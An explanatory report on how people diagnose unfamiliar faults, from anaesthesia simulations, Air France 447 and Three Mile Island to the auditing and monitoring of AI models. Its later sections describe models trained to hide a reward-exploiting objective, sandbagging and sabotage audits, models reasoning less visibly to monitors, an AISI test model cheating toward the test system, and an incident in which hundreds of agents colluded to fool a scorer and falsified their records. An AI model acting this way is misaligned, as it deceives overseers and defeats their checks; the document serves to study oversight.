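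People can also let go of a frame too easily. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008) show this in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, an early version of their 2009 paper. Rudolph had put 39 trainee anaesthetists, one at a time, in a fully staffed operating theatre with a computer-controlled mannequin as the patient. Each trainee took over the care of this "29-year-old woman", who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen soon began to fall because too little air was reaching her lungs. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too small a dose of muscle relaxant could have caused this, but some of the evidence contradicted each explanation. Only a plug of mucus partly blocking the breathing tube fitted all the evidence.

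The trainees had learned about such blockages, so the fault was not new to medicine, but it was hard to diagnose because the signs were ambiguous and time was short. Rudolph recorded what the trainees said about their diagnoses, tests and treatments, reviewed the video with them afterwards, and sorted the trainees into four groups.

| | Stalled | Fixated | Vagabond | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
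| Number of trainees | 2 | 11 | 17 | 9 |
| Different diagnoses considered (average) | 1.5 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Times they considered their favourite diagnosis (average) | 3.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Different treatment steps for a diagnosis (average) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Solved the problem | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

The fixated trainees settled early on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and kept returning to it, often repeating the same step. The largest group, the "diagnostic vagabonds", considered more possibilities than anyone else, but none of them solved the problem because they jumped to the next diagnosis before properly testing the last. So the usual advice for fixation, to consider more possibilities, is not enough on its own. The adaptive trainees considered nearly as many possibilities as the vagabonds, but took more than twice as many steps to follow one up. In an emergency like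 this, treatment also tests the diagnosis. If a doctor treats the patient for asthma and sees no lasting improvement, asthma is probably not the cause.

The nine trainees labelled adaptive were the only ones who reached the right diagnosis, so the label may partly describe success rather than explain it. Trainees who understood the problem better may also have found it easier to think of further steps.

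To see how the groups might arise, Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of a single doctor, who starts with a favourite diagnosis at a plausibility of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The doctor's actions produce new cues, which support the diagnosis if it is right and contradict it if it is wrong. The doctor uses these cues to update the diagnosis's plausibility, but gives them less weight the more plausible it already seems. A rival diagnosis gains plausibility as long as the problem persists. If the rival overtakes the favourite, the doctor switches to it and starts testing again from the beginning.

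The researchers made the fourth diagnosis the correct one and varied only how strongly belief in a diagnosis reduced the weight of new cues. When the effect was strong, the simulated doctor never abandoned the first diagnosis. When it was weak, the doctor rejected three wrong diagnoses and then the right one too, because another diagnosis came to seem more plausible before enough supporting evidence had arrived. A moderate effect worked best. Acting faster could compensate for a weak effect because it brought in evidence sooner. When the researchers sped up the actions of a simulated doctor that had kept switching diagnoses, and changed nothing else, it settled on the right one.

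That last result comes from the model, not from watching trainees. The researchers designed the model to reproduce the groups they had seen, and they admit that other models could do the same. They also assumed that test results never mislead, but real ones can, as the Qantas 32 crew found with their landing-distance program. Some tests are also dangerous. If a fire commander sends people into a building to check a theory, they may die.

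Sieck and colleagues found a hint that experts prefer to understand a situation before deciding what to do. This is a weak argument against early action, because their participants were commenting on written reports and could not act to produce new evidence.

### Air France 447

A crew that misreads a failure can mishandle it even when a procedure exists. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night with 228 people on board when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off. Airbus had a procedure for unreliable airspeed, essentially to hold a set nose angle and engine power. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the crew never called for it. The two copilots, alone in the cockpit at the time, had not practised it at high altitude.

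The pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but neither copilot mentioned it. The BEA thought that the pilot flying might have believed the aircraft was going too fast, in which case raising the nose would have made sense.

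The cues then became misleading. When the measured speed fell very low, the aircraft's computers treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could therefore set the warning off again. The captain returned from his rest but did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board. The crew never understood that they were in a stall, so they had no reason to look for the response to one.

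Later research tested crews on a fault that really was undocumented, because it was invented for the experiment. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten airline crews in an A330 simulator. After a lightning strike, the automatic throttle could still hold thrust constant but cut out whenever a crew asked it to control speed. In this experiment and another with twelve crews, crews that moved frequently between the immediate handling of the aircraft and wider goals, such as where to land, tended to perform better. This is only a correlation, but a crew absorbed in one instrument probably has fewer chances to notice that its frame is wrong.

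### When to trust a hunch

Story-building usually starts from a hunch, and a wrong hunch can feel as convincing as a right one. Klein made his career studying the successes of expert intuition and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made his studying its failures, but when they compared their views, they agreed on most points. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and they have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through practice and good feedback.

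Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Share traders fail the regularity condition, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

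People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected the patients himself, which made his intuitions seem correct.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether people are right, because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is. Kahneman and Klein suggest looking instead at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it. They also warn that professionals may be expert at only part of their job. For example, an auditor who is good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud.

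By this test, a hunch about the cause of a truly new fault deserves little trust, since nobody has had a chance to learn what that fault looks like. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been unexpectedly damaged. Years of fighting ordinary fires would not have taught them when such a building will collapse. A hunch that something is wrong may deserve more trust, because it can draw on long familiarity with how the system normally behaves.

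Even that familiarity takes time to build. Several of the army participants in Sieck and colleagues' study, including some whose peers had nominated them as experts, said their field was too new and complicated to have experts. Many people who oversee AI agents could say the same.

### Can expertise get in the way?

If recognition comes from practice, a great deal of practice might make a person worse at handling exceptions. In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive ones. Routine experts are fast and accurate as long as the task stays the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their methods work, so they can alter a method or invent a new one. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive if their work varied, if mistakes did not have serious consequences, and if those around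 them valued understanding above quick results.

Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch, in *On Being an Expert* (1992), describe an experiment in which bridge players faced a computer that changed the game. Superficial changes, such as new names for the suits, did not especially trouble the experts. But when a basic rule changed, so that whoever played the lowest card led next instead of whoever played the highest, the experts were hurt more than the novices. Erik Dane, in *Reconsidering the Trade-off Between Expertise and Flexibility* (2010), calls the underlying problem entrenchment, in which a person's ideas about a field become so stable that other ways of seeing a problem no longer come to mind. Memory research cited in Bourgeois-Bougrine's *What Does Creativity Mean in Safety-Critical Environments?* (2020) suggests how this could happen: very strong associations between concepts can keep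 people from finding less obvious ones.

This doesn't make novices better diagnosticians than experts, because an expert whose play drops further may still be ahead, having started from a higher level. Bridge is also an odd comparison for a broken machine, because the experimenters changed the rules of the game. When United 232 lost its hydraulics, the laws of aerodynamics stayed the same, so the crew's knowledge of engines and lift was still useful. AI agents may be more like the altered bridge game, since a model update could change how an agent behaves while everything the overseer sees looks the same.

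Experience can also help people notice that an old explanation has failed. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to recognise an anomalous situation a mark of real expertise. Sieck and colleagues report that when Dunbar observed biologists in their laboratories, he found that the more experienced ones were more willing to drop a hypothesis when results contradicted it. The very experienced sometimes went too far and discarded good data that supported their hypothesis, a little like Rudolph's vagabonds.

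Dane did not think entrenchment was inevitable, and he expected it to be weaker in people whose work keeps changing and who pay attention to things outside their field. His argument is theoretical, but it fits Hatano and Inagaki's view that varied work produces adaptive experts, and the Halden researchers' findings on the causes of poor improvisation. The variety of a person's practice, and whether it teaches them why things work, probably matter more than years of experience.

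### What a diagnostician needs

Someone facing a fault that no procedure describes needs:

- enough understanding of the system, even in fragments, to work out what each explanation would predict
- cues that would look different if the current explanation were wrong, in a place where the person will see them
- a safe way to test an explanation, and enough time to see the result
- practice on varied cases, with feedback that shows when a diagnosis was mistaken
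- the habit of asking why a piece of evidence doesn't fit, or a colleague who will ask, along with the patience to finish testing one idea before moving on to the next

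## Do people have mental models of AI systems good enough for diagnosis?

Pilots and reactor operators learn how their machines work from the people who designed them. The United 232 crew knew what the loss of hydraulic fluid meant because engineers had decided what the hydraulics would do and written it down. Nobody can give an AI overseer an equivalent description of a large language model. Developers choose the model's overall structure, its training text and how its answers are scored. Training then automatically adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and no one decides what any particular number is for.

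### What an overseer can know about a trained model

An AI model's behaviour can depend on details that an engineer would not think to check. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for odd behaviour in AI models and then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 was explaining animation code that picked random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two labels in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", which made no difference to how the code ran, the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts.

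An overseer's knowledge of a model also goes out of date quickly, because AI companies replace their models every few months, whereas an airliner type stays in service for decades. Overseers get poor feedback too. A pilot who misjudges a simulated emergency finds out within minutes, but a responder who dismisses a strange transcript may never learn whether that was right. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even researchers usually can't check an explanation of a model's behaviour directly, because nobody knows the true cause.

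People can work with colleagues whose minds they can't inspect because they know roughly what a reasonable person would do. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), an engineer who writes about software reliability, doubts that this carries over to agents, which may pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. He expects more capable agents to be harder to predict. He fears an incident in which agents try to repair a fault, make it worse, and leave people to untangle the fault and the attempted repairs together. He offers no measurements to support this forecast.

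Unlike a pilot in an emergency, a human overseer with access to the AI model can repeat the situation almost exactly, thirty times if necessary, and change one thing each time. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at one or two dollars. But the behaviour has to recur, and they investigated only behaviour that appeared in at least 30% of a model's replies to the same prompt. Something that happened once, halfway through a long run involving hundreds of agents, would be much harder to replay.

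Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting a hunch, a regular environment and practice with good feedback, hold only partly for people who work with AI systems. One version of a model behaves fairly regularly on a familiar kind of task, but each new model weakens that regularity. Daily users get quick feedback on ordinary mistakes, such as code that doesn't run. Feedback on rare and serious failures is mostly missing, because few people see many of them and often nobody establishes the cause.

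### The first blind audit

Researchers can test how well people diagnose a trained model by planting a flaw in one and asking others to find it. The best-known test is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks and colleagues (2025).

Its planted flaw involved a reward model, an AI system that scores another model's answers during training, roughly as a human rater would. Reward models have biases, and a model in training can learn to exploit them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built this habit into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate,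 but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

From the outside, the model just had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. An auditor who noticed the chocolate had detected a symptom, but diagnosing the problem meant recognizing that all the habits came from one objective, getting high scores from the reward model.

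*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The teams' methods included testing the model's behaviour, reading its internal state and analysing its training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed.

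For this model, the training data was something like a design drawing, because the fake Oxford paper in it explained all the odd habits at once. Most overseers are in the position of the team that failed. A bank or hospital that uses another company's model rarely sees the training data.

Three out of four is encouraging, but the result comes from only four teams, and adding more is hard. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer. Auditors also vary in skill, and recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

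### Harder and easier audits

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later game in which a team of three or four auditors had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their real ability in tests. Only two were sandbagging, so the auditors could also fail by raising false alarms. The opposing team had also trained some distracting habits into the models, such as overusing double negatives.

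After 160 person-hours, the auditors had correctly classified one of the five models. They had flagged all three models that weren't sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, which was still worse than chance.

Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. The auditors could fix the problem more reliably than they could identify which models had it.

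One team and a handful of models can't establish a general success rate. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge that deliberately trained sandbagging may be harder to detect than accidental sandbagging.

People did much better when nobody had hidden the flaw. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to conceal it, and mixed them with two benign ones. An AI auditing agent generated about 2,100 test transcripts and summarised its findings. One researcher, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then classified all five models correctly within two hours.

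The agent's overall results revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but that evidence got lost among thousands of other transcripts, many of which showed other erratic behaviour. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the worst scores, and high scores for bizarre behaviour were a particularly useful lead.

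In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 auditors with AI assistance to spot deliberate sabotage in records of AI safety research. Across 104 audits, the auditors did little better than chance and fully identified the sabotage in 17% of cases. The best AI models probably did better.

### What AI auditors reveal about the task

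Researchers now use AI agents to compare auditing methods because an agent can repeat the same audit from scratch as many times as needed. Anthropic found that a single agent solved the Marks game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues created 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tool, which gave the model many varied scraps of text to continue, raised the rate to 58%. Tools for reading the model's internal state helped with some models but made results worse with others.

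The agents' success depended a lot on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, though both types had the same 14 behaviours. So an overseer who has learned to recognise a fault in one model can't assume it will look the same in another.

Agents also misread good evidence. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agents had access to summaries that described this directly, but they mistook it for sycophancy and missed the actual behaviour.

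### Planted flaws and real ones

In all of these experiments, someone knew the right answer, and the auditors had good reason to think there was something to find. An overseer who sees a strange transcript may be dealing with a dangerous new behaviour, a harmless quirk or a bug in the logging software, and nobody can check the diagnosis against a known answer afterwards.

Someone who expects a hidden flaw can easily find one that isn't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from models that had no planted quirk but were given a prompt that forbade them to deny having goals. The auditor concluded there was no hidden quirk in only 8% of trials for one model and 18% for another. It typically reported an invented goal of maximising user engagement. The prompt made that result more likely, but a suspicious person might well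 question a model in a similar way.

Planted flaws can also be unusually easy to find. Narrow extra training tends to leave traces inside a model that are unrelated to the current prompt, so a tool can pick them out as anomalies. Some models even describe their flaws, and *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model stated its planted bias and how often a conversational audit found it. But researchers often train the models to conceal the flaw, which there is no reason to expect with an accidental fault. Success rates on planted flaws therefore can't be applied to real failures, which could be easier or harder to find.

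### What interpretability adds

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model between the prompt and the reply. At each step, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turns an activation into a paragraph of English. One modified copy of the model writes a description of the activation, and a second modified copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original.

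Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the match as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The tool helped researchers diagnose a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. The word did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language, and they found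 such examples when they searched the training data.

In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which could look like deception. The descriptions suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and then used that answer. A separate method of tracing the computation supported this.

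The tool also improved AI agents' results on the Marks game when they had no training data to search. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the tool found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with under 3% for agents without it. The agents still usually failed, but they improved on a task at which the human team without data had failed.

The details of the descriptions are unreliable. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check them by other means. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that prolonged training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

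Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the scoring method itself. A description can contain enough information to identify and rebuild an activation but still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, the tool often describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested, and such descriptions become rarer when researchers make the test more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same would happen if the activation merely registered that the prompt looked artificial. An overseer deciding whether a model behaves differently when it is being watched would need to know which explanation is right.

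Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this tool and two others help predict what a change will do, which is a basic use of a mental model. An AI agent read a transcript and judged whether a particular edit to the prompt would alter the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of the relevant cases.

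That test used fairly small models, and an AI agent rather than a person made the predictions. It also excluded methods that alter a model's internal state and observe the effect, since these would come close to running the experiment itself. For now, interpretability seems most useful for suggesting an explanation or supporting one. If the behaviour recurs, overseers can test an explanation more directly by editing the prompt and running the model again.

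### How well do specialists foresee new behaviour?

Ajeya Cotra, who has written about the risks of advanced AI for years, was one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 she published a list of five things she had got badly wrong before seeing the evidence.

She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, but about 1,200 had been in contact and 700 had joined the attack. When she read reports that agents were leaving notes for each other, she thought this might be a garbled reference to something routine, such as the summaries agents write to save space. The main message board held more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. She had also assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks, but they already had a way to work those out. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the automatic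 scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The other two surprises were that agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and that they made considerable efforts to falsify their own records. The investigators discovered the falsification on their second-to-last day.

Cotra was working from sparse public reports, so some of these errors reflect gaps in the reports more than gaps in her understanding of AI. The account is also one person's recollection. But her mistake about motive is instructive, because a knowledgeable person would have guessed that the motive was to steal the answers. An overseer who made the same assumption would have protected the answers and left the scorer exposed.

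Cotra now expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside an AI company. The last incident was underestimated, which is a reason to take such warnings seriously, but it doesn't make the six-month estimate more reliable.

### Do training rewards already explain the failures?

Some would say that none of this was new. They would argue that the Hugging Face attack was reward hacking on a larger scale than the old boat-racing example, and that an overseer who understands how training rewards shape behaviour already has the mental model needed for diagnosis.

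There is good evidence that this mental model can predict behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 instructions that included a line of code rewarding even numbers, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. Without the line of code, it always gave an odd number.

General knowledge of AI is also often enough to suggest the cause of odd behaviour after the fact. Karvonen and colleagues took four puzzles that researchers had investigated with natural language autoencoders, including the unexpected Russian and the rigged calculator. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every puzzle, and usually every time. They conclude that thinking of the right explanation is often easier than telling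 it apart from the wrong ones.

Sheshadri and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their audits, checking a hypothesis was easy, but coming up with the right one was hard. However, their agents had to discover what was odd about a model, whereas the guessing test began with a description of the oddity. An overseer may face either problem, depending on whether the failure has already appeared.

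An overseer who knows about rewards has reason to protect the scorer and be wary of success that nobody can explain, but can't tell from this which weakness an agent will exploit or whether agents will cooperate. The overseer would not obviously have predicted that some agents would sacrifice their own scores for the group. Even the preference for even numbers was brittle and depended on the details of the prompt. In the Marks game, someone who guessed that the model was chasing rewards could not have predicted that it would add chocolate to recipes, because that behavior came from a fictional paper.

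Other failures have little to do with rewards. Gemma's mistake about random numbers came from the names in the code, and the unexpected Russian was traced to mismatched training examples. Knowledge of training can even mislead an investigation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents all the training data from the Marks game, they did worse than agents given only the first-stage data. The agents with all the data seemed to assume that misbehaviour comes from the later stages, where examples and rewards shape a model's conduct, so they mostly searched there, but the fake Oxford paper was in the first stage.

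The reward explanation is a sensible starting point, but after the event it can be made to fit almost any behavior. An overseer can test it by removing the scoring. If the agent still does the same thing, it isn't chasing that score. Past rewards may have left a habit behind, but that explanation would no longer help anyone predict what the agent will do next.

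## What signs does a misbehaving AI give, and can overseers see them?

Overseers have to notice a failure before they can test explanations for it. They rely on cues to notice it, and a system can be failing badly while its most prominent cues look fine. The accident at Three Mile Island is the standard example.

### The control room at Three Mile Island

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out, as designed. The valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and the reactor began to lose cooling water.

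According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the control room's indicator light for this valve showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and they disregarded other signs that it hadn't.

One of those signs was the temperature of the pipe below the valve. An emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. The shift supervisor remembered seeing about 230°F, and the plant recorded temperatures as high as 285°F. But a slight leak had kept the pipe close to 200°F before the accident, so the crew were used to high readings. The supervisor also assumed that the pipe was still cooling after the valve had briefly opened.

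More than 100 alarms went off during the accident at Three Mile Island, and the crew had no way to suppress the minor ones. One operator later said, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The President's Commission on the accident found that the printer recording the alarms fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off scale because nobody had designed them to follow an accident.

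The operators closed a backup valve at 6:22, soon after an engineer from the reactor's manufacturer asked by telephone whether it was shut, though his question may not have been the reason. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also testified that the crew could think of nothing else to do.

AI agents give many cues like the valve light. A log entry can show that the overseer sent a stop command, but to find out whether the agent has stopped, the overseer has to check whether the agent's programs are still running and its passwords still work.

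### How operators make cues visible

*There Is More to Monitoring a Nuclear Power Plant than Meets the Eye* (Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns, 2000) is a study of nuclear operators during normal operation. The operators' difficulty was picking out the few changes that mattered against a noisy background, not spotting a faint sign of trouble against a quiet one. They coped by adjusting displays and alarms so that important changes stood out and meaningless ones didn't, and by creating cues that the designers had not provided.

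Ryo created a cue the same way, by plotting the flies' front legs, but he had the agent's data. A user who sees only an approval prompt has far less information to rearrange.

### Outputs, actions and resource use

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can use an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

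Outputs are the easiest sign to see. They reveal mistakes that the reader knows how to check for, but a correct answer can come from a faulty method, as it did in the one-fly analysis. Outputs also vary from run to run when nothing is wrong, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of misbehavior.

An agent's actions include the commands it runs, the files it changes and the services it contacts. They are often better evidence than the agent's description of its own work, because other computers may record them too. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, staff accidentally set a task that was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the system that ran the test. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The alert showed that there had been an intrusion attempt, but explaining the attempt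 also required knowing that the task could not be solved honestly.

Most actions are ambiguous. An agent that opens a file of passwords may be stealing them or doing what the user asked, and an overseer needs to know the task to tell which. A harmful plan can also consist entirely of steps that each look routine.

An overseer can track an agent's resource use (computing time, network traffic, the amount of text it produces, and the bill) without understanding its work. A sudden rise may be the first sign that the agent is stuck in a loop or doing something beyond its task. But an honest agent also uses more resources on a hard problem, and some of the worst actions use few resources, such as deleting a database, which can take one short command.

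### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that this first looked like normal variation but had three separate causes in the systems that run the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, citing Anthropic's postmortem, lists them: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

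The faults were hard to separate partly because they overlapped. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a notice in which Anthropic described two of them. One affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and got worse from 29 August. The other affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and to a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, from 26 August to 5 September. So for ten days, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have come from either fault. When the first got worse, an engineer could easily have blamed the second, which had begun three days earlier.

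Overlapping faults also make a diagnosis harder to test. In Rudolph's operating theatre, a treatment that didn't help was evidence against the diagnosis behind it. But if engineers correctly fix one of three faults, complaints continue and the fix seems to have failed, so someone who assumes a single cause may abandon a correct diagnosis.

According to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the company found on 12 September that the second of the notice's two faults had also affected a third model, Opus 3. Ten minutes later, it announced that it had identified the root causes, more than five weeks after the first fault began. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

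User complaints were a valuable sign here because they came from people doing real work, on tasks that no test had anticipated. They were also vague, since a user can report that Claude has got worse but can't see whether the model has changed or a server has sent the request to the wrong place. Some users will complain after any change, and others when nothing has changed.

### OpenAI's sycophancy release

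Users can also like a faulty model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had run automated tests of the updated model's abilities and behaviour, and separate safety tests. It had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Experienced staff had spent time talking to the model, which the company informally called "vibe checks".

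The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the release process had no test for it. The testers did not name it as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions, and it chose to release it.

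By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the effect, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, though each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. This affected the measurements too, because if people tend to reward flattery, an A/B test based on what they like may score a flattering model as an improvement.

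The testers had detected a problem without diagnosing it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions suggest that their hunch deserved some weight, because they knew well how OpenAI's models normally behaved. But the account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so nobody can work out how reliable their unease was. OpenAI resolved to let such impressions block future releases, even when the A/B tests look good.

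Test scores can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that a model could look cooperative in testing and then resist shutdown or collect passwords in real use. It adds that developers have used models to debug the systems that evaluate them, which would give an untrustworthy model a chance to interfere with its own test.

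### Can overseers still rely on the chain of thought?

The chain of thought is often the most informative sign, because it may include the reason for an action as well as the action. IAPS notes that much of what researchers know about sandbagging comes from reading it. An overseer who sees an agent write that it will edit the scoring program already knows much of what is wrong.

Overseers can monitor a model through its chain of thought only if they can follow the text and it contains the reasoning that mattered. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls these properties legibility and coverage, and measures them on hard tasks that the model solves. It does not measure faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought could be clear and complete enough to justify an answer that the model reached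 in some other way.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper from July 2025, warns that developers could unintentionally make a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, a less reliable sign of misbehaviour. The same parts of a model often produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training that makes answers look good can make the reasoning look good as well. The paper also describes a slower way this could happen. If a developer reads the chain of thought to find loopholes in the training tasks, fixes them and trains again, several rounds of this may favour models that exploit loopholes without writing about it.

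Evidence from 2026 suggests that a model's reasoning text is becoming a weaker cue. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control the content of their reasoning text. But by September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new model, Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026).

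AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes measurements that AISI published on 2 December. AISI gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out any working. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve only those that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

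These tests show what models can do when researchers ask them to, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use. The 40-minute figure measures the difficulty of a mathematics problem, so it doesn't show that a model can silently plan 40 minutes of sabotage. A job that would take a person several days probably still requires written reasoning, but deciding to take a shortcut in that job might require very little.

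AISI had expected some of this. It interviewed 25 experts and reviewed the literature for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), which assessed how oversight might change. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026) that some properties were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

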